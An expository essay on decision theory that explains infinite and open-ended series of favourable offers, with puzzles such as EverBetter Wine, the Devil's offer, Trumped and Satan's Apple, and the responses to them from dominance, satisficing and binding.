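# Infinite and Open-Ended Series of Favourable Offers in Decision Theory

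## What it means for each offer in a series to be favourable

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Many of its standard examples concern a single choice. More troublesome are some series of offers in which the agent has equally good reason to accept each offer in turn, but accepting them all leaves her worse off than rejecting them all. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) collects six such puzzles, in which the characters judge every act in some collection to be beneficial but are certain to lose if they perform them all.

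Similar problems arise in ordinary life with finite series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) mentions self-destructive addiction and environmental damage, where each choice can seem to suit a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly.

An offer is favourable if there is good reason to accept it, but "good reason" has at least three senses. A series of offers that looks paradoxical under one sense may be a simple case of carelessness under another.

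### Preference, utility and credence

An agent prefers one option to another when she considers it more desirable or more worth choosing. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and tea to water has transitive preferences over these drinks.

Preferences that form a cycle are easy to imagine. Jay, a fictional job-hunter in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers a very stimulating, badly paid job to a middling one, because the difference in pay seems too small to matter. He prefers the middling job to a dull, very well paid one for the same reason. But he prefers the dull job to the stimulating one, because the difference in pay is now large. No ranking of the three jobs from best to worst can represent these preferences.

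Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. One way to set these numbers is to have the agent compare outcomes with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. A traveller's utilities can be set at 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 for her.

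Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. A walker who thinks rain somewhat likelier than not might have a credence of 0.6 in it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has expected utility 5, so the walker should take it.

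The probability of rain does not depend on whether the agent carries an umbrella. Acts are harder to evaluate when the probability of an outcome varies with the act, because it can vary in two ways. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a single formula for expected utility and derives two theories from it by interpreting the probability of an outcome given an act differently. Evidential decision theory uses the agent's credence in the outcome conditional on her performing the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory uses her credence about what would happen if she performed the act, so the best act is the one with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an act's value as news its auspiciousness and the value of its expected effects its efficacy.

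They usually go together, but not in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a closed box and an open box containing $1,000, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already predicted her choice. The predictor put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

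Suppose utility is linear in dollars. For the evidential theorist, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so she takes only the closed box. The causal theorist points out that the million is already either there or missing, and that nothing the agent does now can change which. If x is her credence that it is there, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000x dollars and both boxes are worth 1,000,000x + 1,000 dollars, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of x.

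The disagreement matters for series of offers because the agent's later choices can play the role that the prediction plays in Newcomb's problem. Accepting an offer today may be evidence that she will accept another tomorrow without causing her to do so.

### Three senses of "favourable"

An offer here is an option that the agent may accept or reject at one point in a series. Suppose a doctor can offer a patient a tablet and a syrup for the same complaint. Either medicine alone helps her and has a utility of +3. Together they react badly and make her very ill, which has a utility of −10. Taking neither has a utility of 0.

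An offer is *favourable on its own* if accepting it is better than rejecting it when the agent accepts no other offer. The tablet and the syrup both meet this condition, since 3 is better than 0.

An offer is *favourable given the past* if accepting it is better than rejecting it, given the offers the agent has already accepted and supposing that she accepts none later. If the doctor offers the tablet first, the tablet qualifies, because the patient has accepted no earlier offer that could make it harmful. Once she has swallowed the tablet, the syrup does not qualify, because it would take her from 3 to −10.

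An offer is *favourable whatever else is chosen*, or *dominant*, if accepting it is better than rejecting it under every pattern of choices about the other offers, earlier and later. Neither medicine is dominant: each is worth taking only if the patient leaves the other alone. (Decision theorists also use the word more widely. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it pays $1,000 more whichever forecast the predictor made. In a series of offers, what varies is the rest of the agent's choices.)

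A dominant offer is also favourable on its own and favourable given the past, since dominance covers both of those situations. But an offer can be favourable in either of these two senses without being favourable in the other. The syrup is favourable on its own but not given the past. A right shoe is useless to someone who owns no other shoe but well worth buying for someone who has just bought the left one, so it is favourable given the past but not on its own.

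A patient who asks only whether each medicine is favourable on its own takes both and ends at −10, which is an easily spotted mistake in reasoning. A patient who also considers what she has already taken stops at 3. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a habit close to the second patient's, called myopic choice, in which an agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make. The myopic agent compares what she holds now with what she would hold after accepting, and ignores the offers still to come.

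In a finite series, this kind of myopia does limited harm. Let V(k) be the value of having accepted the first k offers and no others. If every offer is favourable given the past to an agent who has accepted all the earlier ones, then V(1) is better than V(0), V(2) is better than V(1), and so on up to V(n). If her preferences are also transitive, V(n) is better than V(0), so she finishes better off than she started, though she may have missed something better still.

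Finiteness and transitivity both matter. In an infinite series, the comparisons run from V(0) to V(1) to V(2) and so on but never reach the state of having accepted every offer, so they leave open how that state compares with the start. This is true even when accepting each offer is dominant. In Satan's Apple, a puzzle about an apple divided into infinitely many pieces, taking each piece is dominant, but taking them all is disastrous.

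### Profiles, and choosing all at once or one by one

In these examples, value depends on the agent's combination of choices, or profile. A profile is a complete list of which offers in the series she accepts and which she rejects. The two medicines give four profiles, worth 0, 3, 3 and −10. A series of n offers has 2ⁿ profiles, and an infinite series has infinitely many.

In the all-at-once version of a problem, an agent picks the whole profile in a single decision, as if the patient filled in one order form for both medicines. In the one-by-one version, she decides on each offer as it comes, the tablet on Monday and the syrup on Tuesday. Arntzenius and colleagues call these the synchronic and diachronic versions, and insist on analysing them separately.

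On the order form, two of the four profiles are worth 3, and the patient ticks either one. On Monday, she chooses only whether to swallow a tablet, and the resulting profile also depends on what she does on Tuesday. If she is certain that she will take the syrup on Tuesday whatever happens now, she should refuse the tablet, since refusing leads to 3 and accepting leads to −10. Yet the tablet, as the first offer, is favourable both on its own and given the past, so neither property is enough by itself to show that she should accept.

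In puzzles that present infinitely many offers one at a time, the offers often come faster and faster, so that someone could get through them all. In one from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank makes its offers at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, with each interval half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to one hour, so by 1:00 the bank has made every offer, although there was no last one.

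A task of this kind, with infinitely many steps and a finite duration, is a supertask, a word J. F. Thomson coined in 1954. Four years earlier, Max Black had argued that nobody can complete an infinite series of steps, because it has no final step. *Supertasks* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that completing a task can mean either performing its last step or performing every step, and credits this reply to Thomson and to Earman and Norton. The two meanings are equivalent for finite tasks. A supertask has no last step, but the agent can still perform every step, which is all the decision puzzles require. The puzzles also assume that the agent can choose fast enough, whether or not any actual person could.

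The bank's offers are favourable in some senses but not in others. Each time, the customer receives ten numbered roubles on condition that he then burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. Every acceptance leaves him nine roubles richer, so every offer is favourable both on its own and given the past. If he accepts them all, he has nothing at 1:00, because he has burned each rouble at some moment before then. The offers are not dominant, though, because a customer who is going to accept infinitely many later offers ends with nothing whether or not he takes the 12:00 offer.

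### Money pumps, Dutch books and series with no fixed end

Philosophers have long used two other patterns of self-defeating acceptance to test whether an agent is rational.

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than when she started, even though she prefers to make each trade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex prefers a type A computer to a type B, a B to a C, and a C to an A. He starts with a type C and $100, pays a dollar each time to trade for a B, then an A, then a C, and ends with a type C and $97.

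A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable to an agent given her credences, but that together guarantee her a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

Alex's trades show why the argument about finite series needed transitive preferences. Each trade is favourable given the past, by his own preferences, but after only three he is poorer and has gained nothing. The philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who takes money for each of a thousand tiny increases in an electric current, is in a similar position.

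Alex may get more trading opportunities after the first three, and he has no idea how many. The series is finite but has no fixed end. At any moment he has made some definite number of trades, and at a dollar each he can make at most a hundred before his money runs out. A shopper who receives a new offer every week for the rest of her life also faces a finite series, even if she has no idea when it will end. In the bank's hour of roubles, by contrast, the customer can finish with a profile that contains infinitely many acceptances.

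If every offer is favourable given the past, any finite series leaves an agent with transitive preferences better off than when it began, even if nobody fixed the stopping point beforehand. She can suffer a loss like the rouble customer's only if she accepts infinitely many offers.

People also easily confuse an infinite series of offers with a single choice among infinitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine God offering someone any finite lifespan she names, and Meacham imagines an agent who will receive n dollars for whatever whole number n she picks. Each agent chooses only once, and each possible outcome is finite. Since there is no largest whole number, Meacham's agent could always have done better by naming a larger one.

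## Offers that keep improving, with no best time to stop

An agent who can have any whole number of dollars she names must at least name a number. If she can instead wait while the prize grows, she may never collect anything.

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving for ever, whereas fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad. The problem is when its owner should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the example from the journal *Noûs*.

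Suppose the owner is immortal and patient, and that drinking the wine on day n is worth n/(n+1), which is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. Each day she in effect has an offer to keep the bottle one more day. The offer is always favourable given the past, because the wine will be better tomorrow. But if she accepts every time, she never drinks it, and she would have done better to open it on any day, including the first.

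Edward Gracely introduced a case with higher stakes, the Devil's offer, in 1988. In the version retold in Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012), Ms C is in Hell and may play a game of chance once. If she wins, she goes to Heaven, and if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 today, 2/3 tomorrow, and so on. After a year it is about 0.997268, and waiting another day adds only about 0.000007. But because the joy of Heaven is infinite, even that small increase seems to outweigh one more day of torment. She therefore has the same reason to wait every day, and if she always acts on it, she never leaves.

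The argument depends on the prize being infinite. If escape were worth a million units and each extra day in Hell took away one, Ms C should stop waiting and play on day 999. Waiting from day n to day n+1 raises her chance of escape by 1/((n+1)(n+2)), so it is worthwhile only while (n+1)(n+2) is less than a million. But an infinite prize also creates a problem for the argument. On the usual arithmetic, half of an infinite value is no smaller than two-thirds of it, so multiplying chances by values gives Ms C no reason to wait. The case for waiting has to rest on the simpler idea that a better chance of Heaven is worth a day's pain.

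In a version from Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), the devil tosses one coin today, two tomorrow, three the day after, and so on, and at least one head frees the prisoner. The chance of escape on day n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which passes 99.9% on the tenth day but never reaches 100%.

"Trumped", from Arntzenius and colleagues, involves no chance. A man called Donald arrives in Purgatory, where he will stay for ever unless he accepts a deal from God: one day in Hell, then two days in Heaven, then back to Purgatory. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers to add two more days to his coming stay in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Donald accepts this deal and every later one.

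A day in Heaven counts as +1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0. If Donald stops after n deals, he gets n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of 2n − n = n, so each new deal adds 1. If he never stops, he spends every day in Hell, because each deal puts the new day in Hell first and postpones all the days in Heaven he has earned. He can ruin himself this way without performing a supertask, by accepting one deal a day for eternity.

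### Why "maximise utility" gives no answer

Standard decision theory requires an agent to choose an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other. The owner of the wine has no such option, because drinking it on any given day is worse than drinking it the next day, and never drinking it is worst of all.

In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz discusses a dial that someone may set to any number from 0 to 1. Either extreme causes a disaster, but in between, higher settings have better results. Because no setting is best, the rule "pick the best option" gives no guidance on choosing between 0.8 and 0.9, and it doesn't even rule out 0 and 1. Philosophers use the term "limit assumption" for the assumption that cases like this never arise. Muñoz reports the philosopher Christoph Fehige's remark that nobody has a flawless account of the cases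 in which it fails.

In Fehige's own example, John can relieve n people of starvation by naming any whole number n. The number of people he can help has no upper bound, and neither does Donald's total. After a million deals, Donald could still gain another million, or a billion. The wine's value, by contrast, has an upper bound of 1, which it never reaches. By day 99 it is worth 0.99, so the owner can gain less than 0.01 however much longer she waits.

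Pollock came to think that choices without a best option are ordinary. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices, where delivering it to the first is slightly better. Delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that. Almost any plan can be beaten by adding a useful step to an inferior plan, so Pollock concludes that rational choice cannot be a search for the best plan. The series of plans is endless in a weaker sense than the wine's, since a robot with a limited working life could in principle compare plans for the whole of it. Pollock replies that such a search is completely intractable in the real world.

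### Choosing a lifespan

Philosophers have answered the problem in three main ways, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose God will grant someone any finite lifespan she names, all of it worth living. To begin with, let t years be worth t/(t+100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A hundred years are worth 0.5, and 9,900 years are worth 0.99.

She might ask for an amount that is good enough. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote rejects the view that a rational person must do the best she can for herself, and defends settling for what is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing, a term from economics. Slote defends it as a general part of life, even when something better is available. Meacham uses it only where no option is best, and gives an exact rule. If some acts have the highest expected utility, the agent must perform one of them. If none does, she may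 perform any act whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of a unit of the least upper bound or, if there is no upper bound, is at least 10ⁿ units, for some large n.

With n = 3, the rule permits any lifespan of 99,900 years or more. It works well here, since no other choice could have improved on hers by more than 0.001. It works much less well if utility is unbounded because every year of life is worth one unit. Then n = 3 permits her to ask for 1,000 years, although she could have had a million for the same effort. Nothing in her preferences marks out 1,000 as enough. The threshold also depends on the units. If each month counts as one unit, about 83 years is enough. Meacham adopts the rule for convenience, to keep speaking of what an agent ought to do, and it serves that purpose. But it is a weak account of why 1,000 years is a reasonable request. Satisficing is most attractive when finding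 something better takes time or trouble, and here she only has to name a larger number.

If her utility has an upper bound, Arntzenius and colleagues suggest the admittedly vague guideline of picking a very large number. If it has none, they set aside the question of which choice is rational and only rank the choices, with asking for more years always better than asking for fewer. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it also leaves her without a line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, so asking for one year is only a lower-ranked choice than asking for a million.

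They also ask what would motivate her to name one lifespan rather than another. They compare her to Buridan's ass, which in philosophical legend stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real ass would go to one of them rather than starve. This suggests that she can choose too, but it doesn't make her choice any easier to justify, because she always forgoes something better, whereas the ass loses nothing by picking either bale.

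A harsher answer is that she faces a dilemma in which every choice is wrong. Slote discussed such dilemmas in a 1989 book. On this view, the standard rule needs no change. It requires her to maximise, and no lifespan does so, so whatever she asks for is irrational. The view is consistent, but it implies that asking for a billion happy years is irrational, just as asking for none is. A defender can add that the first request is much less irrational than the second, but then the defender ranks the choices as Arntzenius and colleagues do and adds only that every choice is irrational. That criticism seems pointless if she could not have escaped it by choosing differently.

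It matters little which answer is right if utility has an upper bound, because under any of them she can get as close to the bound as she likes. If utility is unbounded, the ranking seems the most trustworthy, because it relies only on comparisons that everyone accepts.

### When waiting carries a risk

The owner of the wine had to be immortal for the puzzle to arise. Suppose instead that she survives each day with probability 0.999, and that the wine is worthless to her if she dies first. On day n she can drink it for n/(n+1), or plan to drink it tomorrow for an expected 0.999 × (n+1)/(n+2). Waiting is better when

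0.999 × (n+1)² > n(n+2).

Since n(n+2) is (n+1)² − 1, this is the same as (n+1)² < 1,000, which holds up to day 30 and fails from day 31 onwards. She should drink the wine on day 31. Seen from the first day, the possible plans compare like this:

| Day she plans to drink it | Value of the wine | Chance she lives to drink it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.901 |
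| 31 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.906 | 0.897 |
| 365 | 0.997 | 0.695 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

A daily risk of dying of one in a thousand is high for most people. An owner with a 99% chance of surviving each year still has a best day to drink the wine, which is day 190. For either owner, planning to wait longer after the best day lowers the expected value towards zero, which is also the value of never drinking the wine.

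Risk does not always determine when to stop, though. Arntzenius and colleagues mention a realistic variant about a charitable trust, which Cliff Landesman published in 1995. As Clark (2012) describes it in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, someone invests money that will go to an organisation fighting famine and poverty when the trust ends. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If the world lasts for ever, ending the trust later always provides more help for more people, but never ending it helps nobody.

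Clark recommends satisficing. The money grows faster than the problem, so it will eventually be enough to wipe out famine and poverty, and the trust should end then. Clark concedes that this is not satisficing in the usual sense of taking the first option that is good enough, since a much earlier date would probably qualify. The advice suits this trust because its purpose can be completed. A donor who wanted to do as much good as possible could leave the money to grow, and Clark accepts that it would then do further good.

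*The Philanthropist's Paradox*, an essay for people deciding whether to give now or later, mentions several practical reasons to give sooner: the donor may never get round to it, today's opportunities may be better, or the Earth may be destroyed first. The essay sets these aside to concentrate on the puzzle itself, but the last is easy to quantify. In one of its examples, the investment doubles about every fifty years, or grows by roughly 1.4% a year. If the yearly chance of losing everything is higher than that, the donor should give now. If it is lower, say 0.1%, the expected sum grows every year and there is still no best date, even though the chance that the money ever reaches anyone shrinks towards zero the longer the donor waits.

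The owner of the wine avoids this because she gains less from each further day of waiting. On day n, one more day improves the wine by a fraction 1/(n(n+2)) of its current value, which eventually becomes too small to outweigh a fixed risk of dying, however small that risk is. Compound interest adds the same fraction every year, so if it outweighs the risk in one year, it does so in every year.

### What Donald overlooks

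Donald cannot die again, so an appeal to mortality does not resolve his case. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, his mistake is that each evening he considers only whether one more day in Hell is worth two more in Heaven, without considering which later deals he will accept.

Suppose refusing a deal ends the offers, and Donald has already accepted n deals. If he is sure he would refuse tomorrow's deal, accepting today's gives him n+1 instead of n, so he should accept. If he is sure he would accept tomorrow's and all the rest, accepting today's means Hell forever, so he should refuse. In both cases the deal is favourable given the past, but that does not settle whether he should take it, as with the tablet and the syrup.

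Arntzenius and colleagues add that the story is too incomplete to settle what Donald should do, because it leaves out whether he knows which offers are coming. If he has good reason to think the first deal is the only one, he is right to take it. He could give the same reason on the second evening, but hardly on the five-hundredth.

The story also leaves out what happens if Donald refuses. God may offer a new deal once Donald has used up the days in Heaven he has earned. Donald could then spend one day in Hell and two in Heaven, and repeat this for ever, gaining 1 every three days. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite time* describes a principle for comparing futures that never end: if, from some time onwards, the running total of value in one future is always at least as great as in another, then the first is at least as valuable. If Donald stops for good after n deals, his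 running total stays at n once he is back in Purgatory, whereas if he keeps alternating, it eventually passes n and stays above it, whatever n is. So alternating is better than any plan to stop for good, and he should refuse the second deal, go to Heaven, and start again when he gets back.

If refusing does end the offers, he still has to decide when to refuse, and deciding in advance may not be enough. Unless he can bind himself, he can resolve to stop after a thousand deals and still reconsider on the thousandth evening, when one more deal would again be worth one more unit.

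Arntzenius and colleagues call their own diagnosis unsatisfying because it applies only to agents who ignore their later choices. If Donald foresaw that he would accept all the other deals, he would refuse this one and avoid ruin. Such foresight does not help when accepting an offer is dominant, because an agent who takes full account of her later choices will still find it better to accept.

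## Satan's Apple: each piece is worth taking, and taking all is ruin

Donald's mistake was to ignore the deals he would accept later. Arntzenius and colleagues devised Satan's Apple as a case that this mistake can't explain. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden as punishment for greed. Either way, she eats the pieces she takes. She wants most of all to stay in the Garden, and after that to have as much apple as possible.

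Meacham adds sizes and a timetable. Piece 1 is half of the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth, and so on. Eating a piece has a utility equal to its size, and expulsion has a utility of −10. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he has offered every piece by the end of the second minute.

The first n pieces together yield 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The whole apple is worth 1, so taking every piece yields 1 − 10 = −9. Some other profiles compare like this:

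| Pieces Eve takes | Value of the apple she eats | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piece 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| All the even-numbered pieces | 0.333 | −10 | −9.667 |
| All except piece 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −9.5 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Pruss (2022) notes in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions* that Eve is expelled from the Garden even if she takes only the even-numbered pieces of the apple, or only the prime-numbered ones. Of all the choices that get her expelled, taking every piece is the best because it gives her the most to eat, but it is still nine units worse than taking nothing.

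Taking each piece is dominant, which was not true of accepting the bank's offers of roubles. Suppose Eve's choices about every piece except piece 1 are settled. If she takes finitely many of the others, adding piece 1 keeps the number finite, so she stays in the Garden either way and gains 1/2 by taking it. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave either way, and she again gains 1/2 by taking piece 1. The same reasoning applies to piece 2, with a gain of 1/4, and to every later piece.

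Whether eating each piece is dominant, in the sense used here, depends on the exact wording of the penalty. In the simplified version that Rubio (2017) discusses in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, Eve has to leave only if she eats the whole apple. Eating any given piece is then not dominant, because if she is going to eat all the others, she should not eat that one.

Satan's Apple involves no chance, and its utilities are bounded, since every profile is worth between −10 and 1. This matters because people often respond to puzzles about infinity by restricting decision theory so that it no longer covers them. Arntzenius and colleagues list three such restrictions: requiring utilities to have an upper bound, ignoring cases in which an agent divides her credence among infinitely many possibilities, and banning decisions with infinitely many options. The first two do not exclude Satan's Apple. The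 third excludes the version in which Satan offers all the pieces at once. When he offers them one by one, Eve has only two options at a time, so the ban would have to extend to infinite series of decisions. Arntzenius and colleagues regard all these restrictions as ad hoc and would accept them only as a last resort.

### Why the argument works for finitely many offers

Satan's case for taking everything has two premises and a conclusion:

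1. Each piece is favourable whatever else is chosen.
2. If an offer is favourable in that sense, rationality requires the agent to accept it.
3. So rationality requires Eve to take every piece.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. The second is plausible because it is true of any finite series of yes-or-no offers if preferences are transitive.

To prove this, suppose there are n offers, each of them dominant, and consider any profile that rejects at least one. Changing one rejection to an acceptance gives a better profile, because that offer is dominant. Repeating this for each remaining rejection improves the profile every time, and after at most n changes the agent accepts everything. By transitivity, accepting everything is better than the profile she started from. This holds for every starting profile that rejects an offer, so accepting everything is the best she can do.

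If the apple had only three pieces and Eve planned to take just the second, she would get 1/4 of the apple. She could improve her plan by adding the first piece, for a total of 3/4, and then the third, for a total of 7/8.

Now suppose that, in the infinite case, Eve starts with the plan of taking nothing and changes one rejection at a time to an acceptance. The value of her plan rises from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Every change is an improvement, but none of them brings her to the plan of accepting everything. To conclude that accepting everything is no worse than taking nothing, Satan would need a further principle, transfinite transitivity, on which the limit of a converging chain of improvements is no worse than its starting point.

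The proof works for any profile that rejects only finitely many pieces. If Eve plans to take everything except piece 5, changing that one choice means she takes everything and is better off. The same is true if she plans to leave out a thousand pieces and changes all thousand choices. The proof fails for profiles that reject infinitely many pieces, which include every profile that keeps her in the Garden.

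Taking every piece is therefore the only profile that Eve cannot improve by changing a single choice, even though it is disastrous. Changing any finite number of choices would not help either, because she would still have infinitely many pieces and would have less apple. Every other profile leaves out some piece that she would do better to take.

Arntzenius and colleagues prove the finite case in a different way. Someone is choosing an outfit for a party, and her green trousers go better than her other trousers with every combination of shoes, socks and so on. Since she has finitely many outfits, at least one is best. An outfit with other trousers cannot be best, because swapping in the green ones would improve it, so she must wear the green trousers. The proof requires that a best outfit exists, but Eve has no best selection of pieces. She can improve any finite selection by adding a piece,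 and any infinite one by taking nothing instead.

Satan's trap also requires an apple with infinitely many pieces. Suppose Eve had to leave the Garden for taking three or more. If she already had exactly two, a third would leave her 10 units worse off, so taking it would not be dominant. With any finite threshold, some piece would bring her to it, and she could refuse that piece. The infinite apple has no such piece, because no single piece takes her from finitely many to infinitely many.

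### Choosing all the pieces at once

In the all-at-once version, Eve hands Satan a complete list of the pieces she wants. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the second premise here. If rationality always required dominant options, it would require Eve to list every piece, which they argue is absurd because many other lists are better, including a blank one. So in infinite cases, an option can be dominant without being rationally required.

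Every list of pieces is worse than some other, but the list of all the pieces is worse than many others by a wide margin. It falls short of 1, the upper bound on what Eve can get, by 10, while the list of the first ten pieces falls short by less than 0.001. The case against taking everything therefore does not rest only on the existence of a better list. Whatever the right view of choices without a best option, it would be strange if the one list that rationality required were so much worse than so many others.

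Applied to whole lists of pieces, dominance rules out every list, including the complete one, so it does not support taking every piece. As Rubio states the rule, it is irrational to choose a strategy that another dominates. Taking one piece is better than taking none, taking two is better than taking one, and taking any finite number is better than taking them all.

Eve is then in the same position as someone choosing a lifespan whose value has an upper bound, and the advice is just as vague. She should take a large finite number of pieces. She still has good reason to include piece 1, because no list without it can be worth more than 1/2, and any list worth at least 0.999 must contain each of the first nine pieces. This reason comes from comparing complete lists, not from the dominance of taking piece 1, since taking piece one million is also dominant and she can leave that piece out and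 lose almost no value.

### Deciding piece by piece

In the one-by-one version, Eve never chooses a list, and Satan has to speed up his offers to ruin her. Rubio observes that if Eve eats slowly enough, she can go on eating for ever without ever having eaten infinitely many pieces.

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan and how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. Suppose she cannot bind herself, and is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest, while refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. Then taking it leads to −9 and refusing it leads to 0, so she should refuse, even though taking it is dominant. Satan's reasoning held her other choices fixed, but here they depend on whether she takes piece 1.

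The influence has to be extremely reliable, a point that Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. Suppose that after refusing piece 1, Eve would still have a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others. Since there are infinitely many offers, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. Refusing piece 1 would not keep her in the Garden, so she might as well eat it.

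In the no-influence case, Eve is always sure that her present choice does not affect her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues accept Satan's conclusion that she is then rationally required to take every piece. Whatever she believes about her later choices, taking piece k adds 1/2ᵏ to her total. If she expects to stop soon, the piece gives her more apple in the Garden. If she is certain that she will take every other piece, taking piece 1 gives her a total of −9, while refusing it gives her −9.5. Unlike Donald, she has a reason to take the next piece even if she is certain of her ruin.

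Resolving at the start to take only a million pieces doesn't help her either, since she can reconsider after the millionth, just as Donald could after his thousandth deal. She also never reaches a last chance to stop, because however many pieces she has eaten, she would stay in the Garden if she refused all the rest.

Perhaps the fault lies in comparing "take" and "refuse" without considering whole plans. Rubio discusses a weaker rule, from earlier work on the puzzle, that does consider them. It forbids an act only if another available act belongs to some complete plan that is better than every plan containing the first act. Any plan that rejects piece 1 is worth at most 1/2, whereas taking pieces 1 and 2 and then stopping is worth 3/4. So the rule forbids Eve to reject piece 1. When she reaches piece 2, taking pieces 2 and 3 and then stopping is better than any plan that rejects piece 2,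 and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. At each step, she takes a piece because of a plan to stop soon afterwards, and at the next step the rule forbids her to stop so soon. The rule leads to the same disaster even in Rubio's version of the story, where no piece is dominant.

Pruss looks for conditions under which an agent can still safely maximise expected utility at every step. The main conditions are that she always chooses among finitely many sets of bets, that each set depends on events independent of all her other decisions, and that the final outcome is the sum of the separate results. Satan's Apple fails the last condition. The values of the pieces add up to 1, but Eve ends with −9, and no particular piece accounts for the ten-unit difference. Pruss is unsure how much the principle explains. It has so many conditions that it may look ad hoc, and it fails anyway in a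 separate paradox of Pruss's involving unbounded utility. But the condition about sums does help explain Satan's Apple, since Eve could safely take every piece if her total were just the sum of their values.

Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Like Eve, he is sure that no answer affects the later ones. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. In the story he says "0" every time and wins nothing. If he could have formed an intention at the start that made him likelier to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to form it. If he could not, none of his decisions was irrational. Fred is better placed than Eve because he can say "1" every time and win without going against his reasons, whereas she would go against hers by refusing any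 piece.

### The advisors in their cubicles

To make their verdict easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisors, one for each piece, who care only about her interests and decide simultaneously in separate cubicles. Advisor 37 is certain that his decision will not affect anyone else's. One can even imagine that all the others have already decided. Whatever he does, Eve stays in the Garden if finitely many of them took their pieces and has to leave if infinitely many did. Either way, piece 37 gives her a little more apple, about seven trillionths of a unit, so he should take it. Every other advisor can reason the same way, and when they all take their pieces, Eve has to leave.

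The advisors are unselfish and have no conflict of interest. If there were finitely many of them, the earlier proof would guarantee that they did as well for Eve as possible by each taking the dominant option. Game theorists have found the same contrast between finite and infinite cases. Voorneveld (2007), in *The Possibility of Impossible Stairways and Greener Grass*, studies games in which all the players have the same preferences. An action is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. With infinitely many players, the worst outcome can occur when everyone chooses the weakly dominant action, and the best when everyone chooses the other one. In the published paper, *The possibility of impossible stairways*, Voorneveld includes this among the phenomena that cannot arise in finite games.

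A small change to Eve's story illustrates the first half of that result. Suppose she is too upset to eat if she has to leave the Garden, so every infinite selection is worth exactly −10. Taking his piece is then weakly dominant for each advisor, because it helps if finitely many others take theirs and makes no difference otherwise. But if all the advisors take their pieces, Eve gets the worst possible outcome.

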